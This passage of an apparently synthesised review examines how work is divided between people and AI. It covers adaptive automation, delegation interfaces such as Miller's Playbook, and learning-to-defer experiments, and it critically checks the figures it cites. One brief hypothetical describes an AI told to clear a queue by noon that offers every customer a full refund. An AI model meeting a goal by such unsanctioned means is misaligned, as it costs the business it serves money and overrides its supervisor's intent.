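The share of time under automation mostly affected how demanding people found the main task and how well they watched the gauge. They watched the gauge better when automation was on for more of the time.

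The effects of level and timing depended on each other. The level that gave the best performance overall did not give the best performance when the periods of automation were longest. A designer who chooses the level for performance in one trial and the schedule for workload in another could therefore end up with a poor combination, and should test the two together.

The computer in this experiment switched on and off at scheduled times, regardless of what the participant was doing. The experiment therefore tested alternating between manual and automated work, but not whether a system can pick the right moment to switch, which is the main promised benefit of adaptive allocation.

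### The average effect across studies

Johnson's *Teaming With Technology* (2025) gives the broadest recent estimate of the effects of adaptive allocation. (This is a different Johnson from the one who worked on coactive design.) Her meta-analysis narrowed 280 records to 35 studies from 2000 to 2025. It expresses each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two conditions in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. Positive values favour the adaptive system.

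| Outcome | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lower workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | Not stated |
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |

Johnson calls the reduction in workload large, though an effect size of 0.5 is medium by the usual convention. If ratings follow a bell curve, this effect means the average person with an adaptive system reports a lower workload than about 69% of people without one. The safety result comes mostly from indirect measures, such as situation awareness, because accidents seldom occur in laboratory studies.

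These averages have serious problems. The comparison group sometimes had fixed automation and sometimes had none. If people with an adaptive system do better than people working by hand, the benefit may come from having any automation, adaptive or not. Johnson also pools systems that switch by themselves with systems that people switch, so the figures can't show that the system should control the switching.

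Readers have little means of checking Johnson's figures. She promises the standard statistics on how much the studies disagree but doesn't print them, and she doesn't list the 35 studies. All three confidence intervals extend exactly 0.25 on either side of the average, which would be a surprising coincidence for outcomes measured by different sets of studies. She also says Kaber and Endsley found that intermediate levels of automation improved performance, but they found that performance was best with low-level automation.

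She reports that triggers based on the person's state gave the strongest benefits and performance triggers the weakest and least consistent. That ranking is plausible, but she gives no separate estimates for the triggers. None of the studies measured whether people kept their skills over the long term. Two tested manual work after a period with automation. One found no difference between adaptive and fixed automation, and the other found a slight decline after adaptive automation.

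The meta-analysis gives some reason to expect adaptive systems to lower workload, which is consistent with the air traffic experiment. However, the meta-analysis's exact figures are not reliable enough to use in a business case.

### Learning the division of work within fixed rules

Most of the systems so far follow a rule that somebody wrote in advance. *HAAS* (Pelechano, Mestre and colleagues, 2026) lets a learning algorithm work out the division, but only within limits that the organisation sets.

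HAAS first describes each small task with five scores between 0 and 1, which it can combine into a measure of how well the task suits AI:

suitability = 0.35 × repetitiveness + 0.25 × technical depth + 0.20 × (1 − creativity) + 0.10 × (1 − ambiguity) + 0.10 × (1 − human interaction)

A reply about a late parcel might score 0.9 for repetitiveness, 0.2 for technical depth, 0.1 for creativity, 0.1 for ambiguity and 0.4 for human interaction, which gives a combined score of 0.70. A complaint about an injury might score 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, in the same order, which gives 0.29.

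The organisation's rules come next. A rule can settle the matter, for instance by reserving regulatory reviews for people, or it can forbid the AI to work alone on a risky task. The algorithm then picks from whatever arrangements remain:

- the person works alone
- the person leads and the AI assists
- they share the work equally
- the AI leads and the person checks
- the AI works alone

The algorithm is a contextual bandit, which learns by trying an option, scoring the result, and gradually favouring what has worked for similar tasks. It gets no results for the options it didn't choose, so it has to keep experimenting a little. The score combines quality (30%), time (20%), cost (10%) and the person's well-being (40%). After each task, HAAS updates its estimates of the person's fatigue, trust and skill, which can affect the next choice.

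Pelechano and colleagues tested HAAS entirely in simulation. No people did any of the work. They ran five sets of rules, from none to very strict, in a software company and a factory:

| Rules | Software: cost per feature | Software: AI works alone | Factory: cost per batch | Factory: AI works alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €161 | 56% | €147 | 40% |
| Light | €162 | 55% | €145 | 39% |
| Moderate | €185 | 23% | €151 | 15% |
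| Strong | €199 | 0% | €139 | 3% |
| Very strong | €244 | 0% | €145 | 3% |

Stricter rules raised costs in the software setting, but strong rules lowered costs in the factory setting and left its simulated worker less tired. Of eight scenarios, four were cheapest with no rules and four with strong rules. When the standard scenarios ran for twice as long, moderate rules did better than no rules in both settings, perhaps because the algorithm had more time to learn what worked under those rules.

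The factory result depends on how the simulation treats checking. Strong rules mostly moved tasks to the arrangement where the AI leads and the person checks, which leaves the person 10% to 40% of the work. If checking a task took half as long as doing it, as in the earlier complaints office example, some of that saving would disappear.

The simulation also favours AI so heavily that giving it everything was cheapest in all eight scenarios. In the standard software scenario, the AI costs €2 an hour and the person €50, and the AI working alone produces work about three times the quality of the person's. The simulated person can lose skill without practice, but so slowly that removing this effect changed almost nothing over a run. The comparison therefore barely accounts for skill loss, the main long-term drawback of handing everything over.

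Pelechano and colleagues got the same main patterns, with slightly lower quality, in preliminary runs that used real language models instead of the simulated AI. The person was still simulated with equations, and the values for fatigue, trust and skill were informed guesses. HAAS is useful for finding out what a company's assumptions imply before the company tries a new division of work on its staff, but not for testing whether those assumptions are right.

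### How adaptive allocation fails

The simplest failure is for the system to reassign work at the wrong time. If it needs ten minutes of data to recognise overload and a rush lasts eight, the AI takes over just as the handler runs out of work. It may then return the late parcels as the next rush begins. Feigh and colleagues give a more dangerous example, in which an engine fails and the system shows the pilot routine weather updates instead of nearby places to land. Reassigning work also interrupts the person, even when the timing is right.

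People can also lose track of who is doing what. Suppose the AI hands messages about late parcels back to the handler while the handler is on the phone. The handler thinks the AI is still answering them, so nobody does for an hour. If the handler instead answers messages that the AI is still handling, a customer gets two replies, perhaps with different refunds. Johnson warns of a similar danger in emergencies, when a person may not step in because they expect the system to.

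Charles Billings and David Woods, quoted by Prinzel, warned that adaptive automation could seriously threaten the authority that pilots need to keep a flight safe. The same worry applies to a handler who has to answer for every refund but can't stop the system from assigning refunds to the AI.

The evidence on confusion is more encouraging than the warnings. Several simulator studies have found that adaptive systems improve situation awareness, although Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo doubt that this would hold in practice. Much probably depends on the fourth step of the loop. A message such as "AI answering late parcels until the queue is below 40" shows the handler who has the task, why, and when to expect it back. Johnson cites a study in which a simple display of this kind helped people use an adaptive aid correctly.

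Switching can also feel like a reprimand when poor performance triggers it, because every takeover is a sign that the person has done badly, and it usually comes when they are already struggling. Johnson describes experiments by Jürgen Sauer and colleagues in which people sometimes reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety when their performance triggered the switch than when an event did or when they controlled it themselves. Some people worry that the system will take over whenever they falter, and that worry adds to the workload the takeover is supposed to reduce.

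An office could reduce this problem by triggering takeovers when the queue is long, which is nobody's fault, instead of when the handler makes mistakes. Keeping the record of takeovers away from managers would also help, since a handler who expects it to come up at their next appraisal has a reason to rush their replies or hide that they are struggling.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend that adaptive systems at first leave the decision with the person. The system could ask permission before it takes a task, or announce that it will take the task and go ahead unless the person objects. They would let it act without permission only for certain safety responses. Asking permission prevents most surprises, but it adds another message for a handler who may already have a hundred waiting.

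## When the person changes the division of work

Under adaptable allocation, the complaints handler decides when to hand a task over and when to take it back. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo warn that these decisions can add enough to a person's workload to cancel the benefit of delegating.

Researchers who favour adaptable allocation have therefore tried to make delegating quick. The best-known attempt comes from Christopher Miller, who designs control systems for drones, and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman.

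### Directing a machine like a member of staff

*Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) starts from how people delegate to each other. A good manager might tell an experienced employee to "sort out the late parcels" and give a new one instructions for every step. The same manager can leave most of a job to someone and still insist on one detail. People seldom have this freedom with machines, because the designer has usually decided how detailed instructions are. Miller and Parasuraman expect more flexibility to improve performance and situation awareness, even out workload, and help people use automation when it suits the task.

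In Miller's *Delegation Architectures*, the supervisor stays responsible for the result and keeps enough authority to meet that responsibility. The machine needs enough knowledge of the work to fill in what the supervisor leaves out. The supervisor must understand the machine's limits and give more detailed instructions where they doubt its abilities. The two need a shared language for tasks, goals and limits that the supervisor can use in a hurry.

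*Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) identifies three things that a supervisor can adjust: how broad the task is, how much authority the machine has over it, and which resources it may use. In the complaints office, the handler could give the AI all the late parcels instead of one, let it pay refunds without approval, or raise its daily refund budget from £50 to £500. These settings need to fit together, because an AI with all the late parcels but no authority to pay refunds would send the handler too many requests for approval.

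### Five ways to give an instruction

Miller lists five kinds of instruction, which a supervisor can combine. They differ in what the machine has to do in response:

| Kind of instruction | In the complaints office | What the AI has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Everyone with a late parcel should know by tonight when it will arrive" | Achieve this by any available means, or report that it can't |
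| Plan | "Look up the parcel, apologise, and send the new delivery date" | Follow the steps whatever the outcome, or report that it can't |
| Prohibition | "Don't promise a refund" | Avoid this if possible, or report that it can't |
| Requirement | "Include the tracking number" | Do this if possible, or report that it can't |
| Policy | "A fast answer matters more than a small refund" | Choose the options that best fit these priorities |

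The difference between a goal and a plan matters most when something goes wrong. If the courier's website shows an old delivery date, an AI given the plan has done its job once it sends that date to the customer, while an AI given the goal should look for the right date elsewhere. A goal therefore lets the AI deal with more unexpected problems, but makes its actions harder for the handler to predict.

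A policy can work by scoring the options. For example, the shop could award 3 points for settling a complaint within the hour and subtract 1 point for every £10 it refunds. Waiting until tomorrow for the courier's explanation scores 0, so the AI should pay a £20 refund now (3 − 2 = 1) but wait if settling now would cost £40 (3 − 4 = −1). Policies suit situations that nobody can plan for in detail. Miller's example is a commander who sets priorities for battlefield communications before knowing which messages will compete for the network. But a small change in the points can change many decisions, and the person who sets them may not see which ones.

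### How the Playbook works

Miller's main design for delegation, the Playbook, borrows its name from team sports. A captain calls a named play, and the players know roughly what to do but adapt to what happens on the field. Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002), in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*, describe a version for planning missions with several military drones. It works like this:

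1. Designers build a hierarchy of tasks that both the operator and the planning software use. A ground attack, for instance, always includes flying in, attacking the target and flying out. It may also include suppressing the enemy's air defences, which the drones can do in three ways.
2. The operator calls a play by choosing a named task from the hierarchy.
3. They fill in what the play requires, such as the location of the target.
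4. They add as much detail as they like, for instance by opening a smaller task and choosing how the drones should do it.
5. They press "Finish Plan", and the software fills in the rest without changing the operator's choices. If no workable plan exists, it reports the reason, such as a target beyond the range of the fuel.
6. The operator accepts the plan or changes it.

The shared hierarchy allows short instructions because a name such as "Airfield Denial" stands for a set of tasks and their order. Miller reports that an operator could create a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections. To help with longer instructions, the software hides or greys out options that earlier choices have ruled out.

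Miller and colleagues point out that a complete plan would include details no one can sensibly decide before take-off, such as setting the wing flaps to 3.17 degrees at a particular hundredth of a second. Designers therefore choose the lowest level at which a person may need to give instructions and leave everything below it to the software.

The prototype was less flexible than the theory. Operators could give it plans and requirements, but not yet goals or prohibitions, and they couldn't create a new kind of mission. Someone also had to build the hierarchy. An AI agent that understands ordinary language avoids much of that work, but the agent and its handler still need a shared understanding of the task. Asking for "the usual reply" saves time only if both have the same reply in mind.

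### One drone mission at three depths

Miller illustrates the choice with a drone mission called "Overfly target". The mission has four parts: getting the drone into the air, flying it to the target, photographing the target and bringing the drone back. The flight to the target consists of a series of waypoints, which are points on the map that the drone has to pass.

The operator can choose the unit of delegation, or the size of what they hand over. Assuming that the route has eight waypoints, the three depths look like this:

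| Depth | Instructions from the operator | Number | Left to the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| The play | "Overfly this target" | 1 | Choosing a drone, planning the route and everything else |
| The tasks | One instruction for each part of the mission | 4 | Choosing a likely drone and planning the route |
| The waypoints | One for each waypoint, and one for each of the other three parts | 11 | Choosing a likely drone and flying it between waypoints |

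An operator in a hurry can just call the play. If the operator knows about a danger that isn't on the map, they can set all the waypoints themselves, or set only the two that take the drone around the danger and let the software plan the rest of the route. The best argument for the Playbook is that operators can spend effort only on the part where they have information that the software lacks.

Authority is a separate choice. Miller describes seven grades, from full authority to none, and each part of a mission can have its own. One of his examples mixes four of them:

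| Part of the mission | Grade | What the software may do |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into the air | Approval | Propose a plan, then carry it out if the operator agrees |
| Flying to the target | Full | Plan and fly the route without reporting back |
| Taking the photographs | Recommend | Suggest how to do it, while the operator decides and chooses who does it |
| Bringing the drone back | Inform | Act without approval, then report what it did |

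Most of these grades resemble Sheridan and Verplank's levels, but here the operator sets them separately for each task. An organisation can also limit the operator's choice. Miller's example is a standing military rule that a person must approve any release of weapons, however busy the operator is.

### The RoboFlag experiments

Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005), in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, tested a simple Playbook in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. Participants each supervised up to eight robots against an opposing team of the same size. Depending on the version, they could call plays, direct robots by hand from waypoint to waypoint, or both.

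| Experiment | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The delegation interface against an opponent that might attack or defend | Participants won more missions and finished them faster |
| 2 | Having both plays and manual control | Participants performed better with both, but rated their workload slightly higher |
| 3 | Eight interfaces that differed in how broad the instructions could be and whether a play could go to one robot or several | Flexible interfaces led to better performance with four robots, but not with eight |

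So having both options helped and added little workload. A play is quick to call, and manual control lets the operator deal with situations where the play works badly. The unpredictable opponent probably mattered too. If the other team had always attacked, one well-chosen way of controlling the robots might have worked just as well throughout.

The result with eight robots is the most awkward for Miller and Parasuraman's argument. The benefit of flexibility disappeared when people had the most to supervise, which is when they would most want to delegate. Perhaps they had no time to use the extra options, or perhaps careful control of any one robot mattered less to the game when there were eight. The explanation matters to a designer, who could respond to a shortage of time by making the options quicker to use.

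The researchers also built a computer model of the operator's tasks, and its predictions closely matched how workload changed between interfaces. A model like this could help a designer rule out the most demanding interfaces before testing the rest on people.

Research on single robots supports letting operators change the level of autonomy. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin ran two experiments inspired by disaster response, one with a simulated robot and one with a real robot in a realistic setting. Operators who could switch levels did better at navigation than those limited to a single mode, such as full remote control. They presumably had more attention to spare for choosing a level with one robot than someone looking after eight would.

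### When no play fits

How well a play works depends on how well it fits the situation. The complaints office might have a play called "late parcel" that apologises and sends a new delivery date, but a customer writes that the courier left the parcel with a neighbour who refuses to hand it over. A handler who has called "late parcel" fifty times that day may call it again out of habit, or may no longer remember how to resolve a delivery dispute by hand.

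In 2010, Tyler Shaw and colleagues, including Miller and Parasuraman, tested for this kind of harm. People controlled three simulated drones and then faced an unexpected event that called for manual control because the plays suited it badly. They responded fastest when they had access to both the highest-level plays and manual control. So the plays didn't seem to make people slower to take over, at least in a short experiment, though someone who had used little else for a year might do worse.

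A machine can also carry out a suitable play in an unacceptable way. *Trust and Delegation* (Miller, 2014) compares this with calling a "Hail Mary" in American football, a long pass to one of several players who have run far up the field. The captain doesn't have to tell the team not to shoot their opponents, because everyone already knows the rules of the game and of society. Machines may lack this knowledge. An AI told to clear the queue by noon might do so by offering every customer a full refund.

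The supervisor can't rule out every such possibility in advance, because writing an instruction that covered everything would amount to writing a program. Miller proposes building some of the shared background into the machine. A drone, for example, should warn the operator before it starts a play that would leave it with barely enough fuel to return. In the complaints office, a fixed limit on total refunds would prevent the worst outcome without the handler having to mention it each time. Miller admits that combining explicit instructions with unstated assumptions will still produce surprises.

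### Comparing control by the person and the system

Jürgen Sauer and colleagues compared the two kinds of switching. They trained 36 people for three hours on a simulated, highly automated industrial process, then tested them for four hours, both in quiet and with noise to cause stress. For some participants the automation changed after particular events, for others it changed after poor performance, and the rest controlled it themselves.

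No arrangement clearly led to better performance. Johnson attributes this to a low-stress setting, but that doesn't quite fit an experiment that included noise. The small sample is a more likely explanation, because with about twelve people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The arrangements did differ in how people worked and felt. Those who controlled the automation managed the system more actively and, Johnson reports, had more self-confidence. They also avoided the extra fatigue and anxiety that people sometimes reported when their own mistakes triggered the switch. These are good reasons to give people control even if output stays the same. Johnson suggests that control may also protect skills, because people can choose less automation when they want practice, though they can also choose never to practise.

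In another experiment, Sauer and colleagues divided 60 people into three groups. One group could change the level of automation freely, another received prompts to consider a change, and the third had to make a choice. All three arrangements limited the harm from noise, partly because people chose more automation when it was noisy.

This is encouraging because it suggests that people under stress can recognise that they need help and arrange it. However, noise makes work unpleasant but still leaves people time to change a setting, which a hundred new complaints would not. The experiment also compared only different forms of choice, so it can't show how the same people would have done with a well-chosen fixed level.

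### When an aid costs more to engage than it saves

In 1993, the engineer Alex Kirlik argued that people can be right to leave an aid off, because turning it on and managing it takes effort they could put into the task. Designers, however, often treat an unused aid as a sign that people distrust it or don't understand it. Hancock raises a related problem with repeatedly switching between manual and automatic work, which places extra demands on people whenever they take over a task, give it up or resume it.

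The condition for using an aid is simple. Let h be the total time it takes to hand over a batch of cases and take it back, s the time the aid saves on each case, and n the number of cases. Then the aid is worth engaging if

n × s > h

If the handler needs four minutes to brief the AI and two to take the work back, and the AI saves a minute and a half per complaint, they need more than four complaints to save time overall. For a batch of three, they should leave the AI off. A manager who saw only how rarely the handler used the AI might wrongly classify this sensible choice as disuse.

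Deciding whether to hand over a batch takes time too. Suppose 20 batches arrive in a day, five with six complaints each and fifteen with two. Handing over a batch of six saves three minutes, so the AI could save 15 minutes a day. If the handler spends half a minute thinking about every batch, the decisions take up 10 of those minutes. A standing rule to hand over any batch of more than four complaints would keep nearly all of the saving, and the handler could still overrule it for an unusual batch.

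Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend something similar for soldiers, who would specify before a mission when the automation should take over. They cite the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a system for US Army helicopter pilots, as an existing example. The system still changes the division of work in response to events, but the person chose the conditions in advance, when they had time to think. As with any event-based trigger, the person needs a quick way to step in when something unforeseen happens.

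### Whether more choice is better

Besides choosing who does a task, people can choose how much information an automated system gives about itself. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues studied this choice in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*. People used the automation more accurately when it was more transparent, but letting them choose the amount of information did not make them more accurate than a fixed setting did.

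There is a general reason to expect results like this. A choice between two settings can improve accuracy only if the better setting changes from case to case and the person can tell when. If detailed explanations are better in 90% of cases, a designer who leaves them on permanently will be right 90% of the time. Someone who chooses afresh each time has to be right more often than that to do better, even before counting the effort of choosing. If each setting is better in half the cases, being right 60% of the time is enough. (This assumes that a wrong setting does equal harm in either direction.)

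The same reasoning helps explain why choice was more useful in RoboFlag. The opponent's behaviour varied, so the best way to control the robots probably varied too, and the operators could see what the opponent was doing. In an office, it may be worth letting people choose which messages the AI answers, but letting them choose the length of its explanations may add a menu without helping them much.

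Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025), in *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, begin by noting that operators prefer to decide when to engage an aid but seldom use it appropriately. Operators also tend to make decisions on too little evidence. In the experiment, participants studied the movements of ships with help from a machine-learning aid. At first they had to gather a lot of evidence and use the aid heavily. Later they could decide for themselves how much evidence to gather and how much to use the aid.

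Once they were free to choose, participants gathered less evidence and used the aid less than the training had required, but they still did better than on trials without the aid. A short period of required use may therefore be a good way to introduce an AI tool, since it lets people see what the tool can do before they decide how much to use it. The comparison with unaided trials doesn't separate the effect of the training from the effect of having the aid.

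### Switching roles with an AI

Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, studied when people change roles if they can do so at every turn. In their study, 21 members of a chess club played a game in which the player and an AI shared each move. One partner, the "brain", chose the type of piece, such as a knight, and the other, the "hand", chose where to move it. The player picked a role at the start of every turn, so they always delegated half of the decision and could only choose which half.

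Players switched roles 405 times over 1,167 moves, or about once every three moves. Their moves tended to be worse just after a switch. On the analysed turns, the average loss compared with the best available move was 0.79 of a pawn after a switch and 0.60 otherwise. After allowing for differences between players, Nargund and colleagues estimated that the loss was 29% greater after a switch.

Changing roles may have interrupted the players' plans, but the result doesn't prove that switching caused the worse moves. Players may have switched when they were already struggling. Their gaze wandered more widely over the board before a switch, which fits this explanation. But a computer measure of how critical the position was did not differ significantly before switches, so the positions may have been no harder. The AI also made half of every decision, so it may have caused some of the bad moves.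 A comparison with players who kept one role throughout would help show whether the freedom to switch was worth having.

In interviews, players gave sensible reasons for their choices. Many let the AI choose the piece when they faced too many options, and chose it themselves when they feared that the AI would lose something valuable. Some tested the AI on easy turns to see how good it was. Time pressure led players to opposite choices. One became the hand to avoid predicting what the AI would do with a piece, while another became the brain because the AI would make the move quickly. A system that assigned everyone the same role when time ran short would have given one of them a role they didn't want.

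Other choices came from mistaken beliefs about the AI. It played at the same intermediate level throughout, but one player became convinced it was deliberately making worse moves as the game went on, and another concluded that it could play well but sometimes chose not to. Both tried to restrict what it could do. Their caution may have been reasonable with a partner that made mistakes, but their explanations were wrong and could have led them to restrict the AI in positions where it would have helped.

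Nargund and colleagues also trained software to predict switches from the player's gaze, the time and the state of the game. It scored 0.56 on a scale where random guessing would score 0.39 and perfect prediction 1. They hope such predictions could help an AI recognise when someone wants to change roles. At this accuracy, an AI that offered to switch roles whenever it predicted a switch would often interrupt people who were happy with their role. Even perfect predictions would only identify when players wanted to switch, which in these games was often just before a poor move.

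## Choosing which cases go to the AI and which to the person

A handler who gives the AI all the complaints about late parcels includes the few that it will get wrong. Cases can also be assigned one at a time. If people and AI make different mistakes, dividing the cases well can give better results than either would achieve alone. Researchers call this complementarity.

### The rule for a single case

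If only accuracy matters, each case should go to whichever party is more likely to get it right. Suppose the complaints office has 100 refunds to decide. On the 70 routine ones, the AI is right 95% of the time and the handler 80%. On the 30 unusual ones, the AI is right 60% of the time and the handler 75%.

| Who decides | Routine cases right | Unusual cases right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI decides everything | 66.5 | 18 | 84.5 |
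| The handler decides everything | 56 | 22.5 | 78.5 |
| The AI takes the routine cases, the handler the unusual ones | 66.5 | 22.5 | 89 |
| The handler takes 30 cases at random, the AI the rest | 63.35 | 19.35 | 82.7 |

The handler does the same amount of work in the last two rows, but the random split is worse than leaving everything to the AI. Each unusual case the handler takes adds 0.15 correct decisions on average, and each routine case subtracts 0.15. So the handler improves on the AI only if more than half of the cases they take are unusual, and only 30% of randomly picked cases would be.

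The handler's time also costs money. Let p be the chance that the handler gets a case right, q the chance that the AI does, V the cost of a mistake and c the cost of the handler's time on the case. The handler should take the case if

(p − q) × V > c

If six minutes of the handler's time cost £2, taking an unusual case is worthwhile when a mistake costs more than about £13. A shop where the average mistake costs £10 would save money by giving the AI all 100 refunds, even though it would get 4.5 more of them wrong. For a customer with an injury, a mistake might cost £5,000, and then an advantage of a single percentage point is worth £50. (An adaptive system could also raise c when the queue is long.)

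Overall accuracy doesn't show whether splitting the cases can help. The AI could also reach 84.5% and the handler 78.5% if the AI were six points better on every kind of complaint, and then no split by kind of complaint would help. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) work out formal conditions for complementarity and conclude that it depends on whether each party can correct the other's errors. They also cite a proof that no rule using only the two overall accuracies can generally achieve complementarity. A shop therefore needs to know how well the handler and the AI do on each kind of complaint, which is much harder to measure than an average.

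### People delegating and AI delegating

*Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known experiments on dividing cases between people and AI. In the first, 449 online workers each labeled 100 photographs, choosing from ten options for each one. The AI was an image classifier from Google.

One group labeled the images alone. People in a second group could hand any image to the AI. They knew its overall accuracy but didn't see its answers, and they earned five cents for each correct label, whether they or the AI had chosen it.

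A third group also labelled every image, and the researchers used their labels to simulate the AI delegating images to them. The AI gives each of its labels a score for how likely it is to be right. When that score was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone, the person's label counted instead of the AI's.

| Who labelled the images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
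| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that could delegate to people | 87.0% |
| Best possible with hindsight | 89.9% |

The last row counts an image as correct if either the person or the AI labelled it correctly. It implies that the average person was right about 13 of the 23 images that the AI got wrong, so dividing the images well could have raised accuracy considerably. People who could delegate achieved almost none of this gain. They did not do significantly better than people who worked alone, and they did significantly worse than the AI.

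Letting the AI delegate cases to people achieved most of the possible gain. Only three of the 146 people in that group would have made the AI's results worse. The exact threshold mattered little, since accuracy stayed above 84% for any threshold between 65% and 81%.

### Why people delegated badly

Fügener and colleagues considered three explanations: people might not know a good strategy, might not want to use the AI, or might not be able to tell which images were hard for them. They tested these on another 453 people, who also rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. One group delegated as they liked. A second group received advice to keep only the images they rated 4. For a third group, the software applied that rule.

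| Group | Share of images delegated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Strategy explained | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Strategy enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% |

People who heard the advice mostly followed it, so they were not refusing to use the AI. But even enforcing the strategy only raised their performance to that of the AI working alone.

The researchers' explanation is that people lack metaknowledge, an accurate sense of what they do and don't know. In the first experiment, people delegated sensibly among the 59 easier images, handing over the harder ones more often. But among the 41 images that fewer than 70% of people got right, they were about as likely to hand over an image that most people could label as one that hardly anyone could. In the second experiment, their certainty ratings showed the same pattern.

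This diagnosis seems right for hard images but incomplete. When people in the free-choice group kept an image, they were right 43%, 52%, 68% and 87% of the time, from the lowest level of certainty to the highest, so their certainty did help predict whether they were right. The strategy may have failed partly because the AI also struggled with the images that puzzled people. If people in the enforced group were right on 87% of the images they kept, the AI must have been right on only 59% of those it received. Someone who is 68% likely to be right shouldn't hand an image to an AI that is 59% likely to be right, however unsure they feel. The 59% estimate is rough, because people may have claimed to be certain in order to keep images.

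Feedback didn't help either. In a third experiment, half of the 289 participants saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one after each image. They delegated 12.4% of the images and scored 54.4%, against 12.0% and 53.4% for people without feedback. The typical participant in either group delegated only one image in a hundred, although the AI would have scored 77%. This is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that people were willing to use the AI. However, both groups were much less accurate than participants in the earlier experiments, so many of them may not have been trying.

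A fourth experiment used blurrier images, which cut the AI's accuracy from 77% to 54%. People were right 48.1% of the time on their own and 51.2% when they could delegate. When the AI delegated instead, accuracy reached about 63% with the best threshold, so its scores were still useful for deciding what to delegate, even on images harder than those it had learned from. This matters in an office, where the AI will regularly handle products and problems that are new to it.

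### Giving people more information

People might choose better which cases to delegate if they knew more about the cases and the AI. *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 240 people, who used age, education, occupation and working hours to judge whether Americans earned more than $50,000 a year. Each person saw twelve cases and decided which to delegate to the AI. They then judged all twelve themselves, so the researchers could score the person alone and the person and AI together.

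Some participants could look up facts about the data, such as the share of people in an occupation who earn more than $50,000. Others could look up how accurate the AI was for people in that occupation. A third group had both kinds of information, and a control group had neither.

| Information | Gain in team accuracy over the control group |
|---|---|
| About the data | 1.7 points, not significant |
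| About the AI | 2.5 points, not significant |
| About both | 7.2 points, significant |

A likely explanation is that to delegate well, people have to compare their own chances of being right with the AI's. Facts about incomes help them judge their own chances, and the AI's record helps them judge the AI's, so they need both. People with both kinds of information did not delegate significantly more cases than the control group, so they seem to have chosen better cases to delegate.

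The gain is less than one extra correct answer in twelve, compared with people who delegated without help, who are easier to outperform than the AI. People with both kinds of information also reported a higher mental load. A complaints handler could look up two figures for a difficult refund, but probably not for each of the hundred messages that arrive before noon.

### Learning to defer

The other approach is to let software choose. Fügener and colleagues' AI compared its score for each image with one fixed number, the accuracy of the average person. An algorithm that learns to defer also estimates how likely a person is to be right about each case.

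Its input is a set of past cases, each with the correct answer and the answer that a person gave. Its objective is to make the following total as small as possible:

mistakes on cases the AI keeps + mistakes by the person on deferred cases + k × number of deferred cases

Here k is the cost of the person's time per case divided by the cost of a mistake. If a mistake costs £40 and the handler's time costs £2 per case, k is 0.05. The output for a new case is either an answer or a decision to defer to the person.

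A simple version uses two models. One learns to answer the cases, and the other learns to predict whether a person would answer them correctly. For a new complaint, the first model might estimate a 62% chance that its own answer is right, and the second a 74% chance that the handler's would be. The handler's 12-point advantage exceeds the 5 points needed to justify using their time, so the software defers to the handler. This applies the rule for a single case, using estimates instead of the true probabilities.

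More ambitious versions train the parts together, so that the AI can concentrate on the cases it will keep rather than those it will defer. Finding the best such system is computationally infeasible in general, according to work that Campagner and colleagues cite, so developers must use approximations.

Getting the data may be harder for an office than doing the computation. The algorithm needs the handler's answers to many complaints, including the kinds that the AI will later take over. A new handler has no record, and an experienced handler's record goes out of date as they get better at some things and worse at others. Once the handler sees only deferred cases, the software gets no new data on how well they would do on the rest. The office would have to send the handler some routine complaints now and then to keep the estimates current.

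### How people do with the cases an AI gives them

Fügener and colleagues' participants didn't know that an AI might pass them images, so the results can't show how people react to receiving only the cases an AI defers. In *The Effect of AI Delegation on Human Task Performance and Task Satisfaction*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) studied this in 196 people, using the two-model version of learning to defer. The models learned from distorted photographs that other people had labelled.

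Each participant labelled 20 images. One group knew that the AI had deferred the images they received. Another group received deferred images without knowing it, and a control group received randomly chosen images.

| Group | Accuracy | Satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred images, informed | 84.5% | 3.65 |
| Deferred images, not informed | 83.7% | 3.62 |
| Random images | 67.1% | 3.35 |

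The AI would have been right on only 60% of the deferred images. Combining the informed group's answers on these images with the AI's answers on the rest gives a team accuracy of 80.0%, compared with 75.8% for the AI alone. These figures imply that people raised accuracy by four points while judging only about 17% of the images.

The algorithm picked images that suited people, so the jump from 67.1% to 84.5% doesn't mean that they became better at labelling. Hemmer and colleagues also argue that receiving these images made people more confident, which improved their accuracy and satisfaction. But confidence was measured after the task, so people may have felt confident because they had done well. People who knew that an AI had chosen their work seemed not to mind, at least during a ten-minute task.

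It could be different in a job. People found the images they received relatively easy, but the cases an office AI defers could be hard for everyone.

### Designing an AI for the cases it will receive

People who delegate cases to an AI can sort them only by what they can see. Two complaints may look identical to the person handling them even though the AI would get one right and the other wrong. In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) ask how to design an AI for someone in this position.

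In one model, the person and the machine have different information about each case. The person groups cases that look the same to them into a category, then either hands the whole category to the machine or keeps it. The machine acts on the information it has about each case it receives, and nobody reviews its choice.

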